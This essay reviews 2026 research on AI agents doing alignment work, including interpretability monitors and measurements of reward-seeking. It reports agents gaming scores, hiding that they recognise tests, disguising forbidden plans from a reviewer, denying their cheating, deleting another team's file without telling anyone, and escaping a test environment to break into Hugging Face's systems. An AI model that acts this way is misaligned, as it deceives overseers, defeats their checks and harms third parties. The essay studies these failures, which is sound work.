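Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. In this problem, a strong language model has to learn from examples labeled by a weaker model that makes many mistakes. The agents looked for training methods that would make the strong model much better than the weak one. Each method was scored by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, if the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time after training on correct labels, a score of 0.23 means the strong model reached 64.6 percent.

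Two researchers set a human baseline by spending seven days tuning four published methods on a task that involved choosing the better of two chat replies. Their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task for five days, or 800 hours in all, proposing ideas, running experiments and reading each other's findings. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents had several advantages in this comparison. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adjusting old methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so part of their lead may be luck. But the gap is too large for luck to explain much of it, and the researchers had expected some of the agents' ideas to fail.

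The methods held up only partly outside the original task. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding model worse. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They tested only one idea, with a crude way of reading the model's preferences, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models. But it suggests that the agents had found tricks suited to two small models and a few datasets.

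The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and used that answer without consulting the teacher. Others ran the programs they were supposed to be judging, or worked out some of the hidden labels from changes in their score. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

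### Repairing known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI on something closer to a safety team's everyday work. It covered ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, and shared the result with the others. They continued for up to two days.

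Each fault had three to five benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on them, so a method that made large improvements on three benchmarks and none on the fourth scored zero. Another copy of Claude read each program before it ran and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. The researchers kept a further benchmark for testing, which the agents never saw.

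The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. The leading method for each of the ten faults improved the model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in an audit with Petri, a tool that has an AI hold long adversarial conversations with a model to draw out bad behavior.

For the human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on a proposal. Their proposals covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human method. But each researcher had to submit a proposal without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.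 The size of the agents' lead also depends heavily on which human baseline is used. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with an average of 20 percent for six human researchers, but that Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

Most of the agents' ideas came from published work. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98 percent trained the model on its own unflattering answers, a variation on a known technique. The agents' ideas were not obviously less original than those people proposed. An AI judge scored the winning method for flattery 39 for novelty and the human ideas 36. When the researchers started new runs from a human idea, the agents did no better than those that chose their own direction.

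The final experiment comes closest to what people hoped for in 2021. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could change only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 percent of the gap on Petri's audit using about 2,400 examples, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

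The weaker model was only two points behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index, or roughly two months of progress at the rate OpenAI's best models improved after o3. If one model could safely align the next over many steps that small, AI might keep alignment up to date with little human help. But Sonnet was optimizing the audit score directly, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

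These results count against Soares's expectation that AI made of shallow patterns would not be enough. The agents did useful work on real alignment problems for about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. The results count less against Yudkowsky's position, because a method that stops a model from flattering its users is modest help. He had expected that AI could give safe but modest help, and thought it would not save anyone.

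### Reading a model's internal activity

Shah suggested in 2021 that AI might inspect a neural network and describe its parts in words. Two Anthropic projects from 2026 do this in different ways.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of language models trained to translate activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it works, into text and back. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

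Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model internally registered that it was being tested but did not mention it. The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents and had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

However, the training does not directly reward truthfulness, so a description can help to recover the numbers and still contain false statements. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a critical blog post about the method, points out that the descriptions also depend on which layer of the network one examines, so an auditor needs other evidence before relying on a recurring theme.

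In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose individual neurons that seemed relevant to a topic. These neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Shone and Dunlap also used the neurons to study methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it, which a developer who looked only at the model's answers could easily miss.

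Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account has been hard to reach, but turning a network's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

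The change is partly because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Yudkowsky had said that better inspection would give people stronger evidence of danger but no way to remove the danger. So far he has been fairly right about the evidence, but developers can use what they learn from inspection tools to change the next round of training.

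### Scored research and judged research

Nearly all the successes above came on problems where the results could be scored automatically. Wen and colleagues call such problems "outcome-gradable" and chose theirs for this reason. The known faults had benchmarks, and even the auditing test had an answer key, because researchers had planted the flaw that the agents were looking for. Somebody auditing a new model has no such key, so if they find nothing, they cannot tell whether the model has no flaw or they missed one.

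Other alignment research needs a person to judge its quality. This includes deciding which failures to worry about, judging whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a much larger one, and assessing an argument that a new system is safe. Anthropic said in April that its result was not a sign that AI models had become general-purpose alignment scientists, and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

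The boundary between work that can be scored and work that needs judgment is not fixed. Someone has to decide beforehand what a benchmark should measure, and Petri's scores come from an AI that reads and assesses conversations. Wen and colleagues think good tests are becoming the scarce resource in alignment research, since agents can now supply the ideas and the experiments. They also hope that better ways of learning from a weak teacher would let people train agents to assess work that has no simple score. The agents did not need that ability to find their method, because they found it on tasks with known answers.

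One difficulty is that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too mild in earlier models for anyone to measure. Chen and colleagues raise another that bears on the length of the human-level period. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Five agents working in parallel can test 150 methods in 15 hours if each method takes half an hour to train. If each test took three days, the same search would take three months, nearly as long as METR's time horizons were taking to double. Alignment research could then fall behind even if agents did all of it and did it well.

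Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more skeptical about judged work. Their concern, as Chen and colleagues describe it, is that people with flawed judgment will miss an agent's mistakes. One test they propose is whether agents can correctly combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Suppose ten experiments support a safety claim and each has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion if they are independent, but 10 percent if they share a dataset and mislead only when it is faulty. An agent could confuse the two cases even in an honest and careful report. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving agents the notes from a finished research project and comparing how well they and people continue it, which would provide a human baseline for work that nobody can score directly.

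Some evidence supports the other side. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, and Christiano had argued that the same was true of nearly every field. Wen and colleagues expect the methods to become harder to understand and check if people reward agents only for results, because the agents may eventually find methods that work for reasons nobody can follow.

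People still disagree about the larger picture roughly as they did in 2021. Anthropic wrote in August that automated alignment training "could become practical in the near term". Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the technical problems of AI safety were not solved. He thought Anthropic was doing well if its methods could solve these problems, but that if the problems were far beyond those methods, "things look rather grim for everyone". The agents' results cannot settle the disagreement, because their benchmarks cover only the problems people already know how to describe.

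### Pleasing the grader

An agent that does research well may still be pursuing a different goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever it believes its grader rewards.

It is hard to tell from behavior alone whether a model is trying to please its grader. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader prefers a certain style of computer code, and the model starts to write in that style. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like the style too. The researchers therefore trained the model further on invented documents that stated as fact that the grader wanted one kind of behavior and that the users or developers wanted a conflicting one. They then watched which preference the model followed.

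They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. Since all the versions came from the same run, the reinforcement learning most likely caused the increase.

When research is scored by a benchmark, an agent that wants to please its grader will work hard on the benchmark, which is useful as long as the benchmark measures the right thing. When a person judges the research by reading a report, the same agent would write whatever it expected that person to approve of, and the approval would be least informative where the person was least able to check the work. Yudkowsky predicted this problem with human raters in 2021. It connects two objections from that time, because the less well people can check research, the more they depend on the motives of whoever did it.

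The experiment does not show that released models behave this way, since developers add safety training that these versions of o3 lacked. It also does not show that a model seeks power or would sabotage research it disliked. A model that pursues only a high grade is a poor judge of its own work, but it has no particular reason to prefer that alignment fail.

### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker's "reward hacking" score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still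 using and did not report it.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

High ability does not make frequent cheating unavoidable, since some of the most capable models cheat least. But even low rates add up over a research project. If a project consists of 50 separate runs and cheating in one is independent of the others, a model that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs has about a two in three chance of completing the project without cheating. At 4.1 percent, the chance is about one in eight.

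These rates are for everyday tasks in scenarios that Gray Swan designed, so they may not carry over to research. They could also understate misbehavior, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in their August study, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. They found the cheating mainly by reading the agents' written reasoning, and they warn that this might not work on future models.

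AI agents can become much more likely to cheat when they work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of them cheated in the first round. Of those who then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with no earlier work to copy, compared with 32 percent of the others.

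This matters because both of Anthropic's studies had agents share their findings, and sharing seemed to improve the research. Agents cheated far less in the August study than in Vaid's, perhaps because the rules were explicit and a reviewer read every program before it ran. The same models may therefore cheat much more in one research team than in another.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit it when asked. AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat. It treats its figures as minimum estimates because the AI it uses to detect cheating may miss some cases.

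The most serious known case happened the same month, when several OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Gray Swan results, describes the break-in as reward hacking. On that reading, the agents were trying to get a better score and had no larger plan. The break-in is a small example of the danger Yudkowsky saw in any system that pursues a goal well enough. It is also a failure that people noticed and could study while the damage was still limited, which is what Christiano and Shah had hoped a long human-level period would provide.
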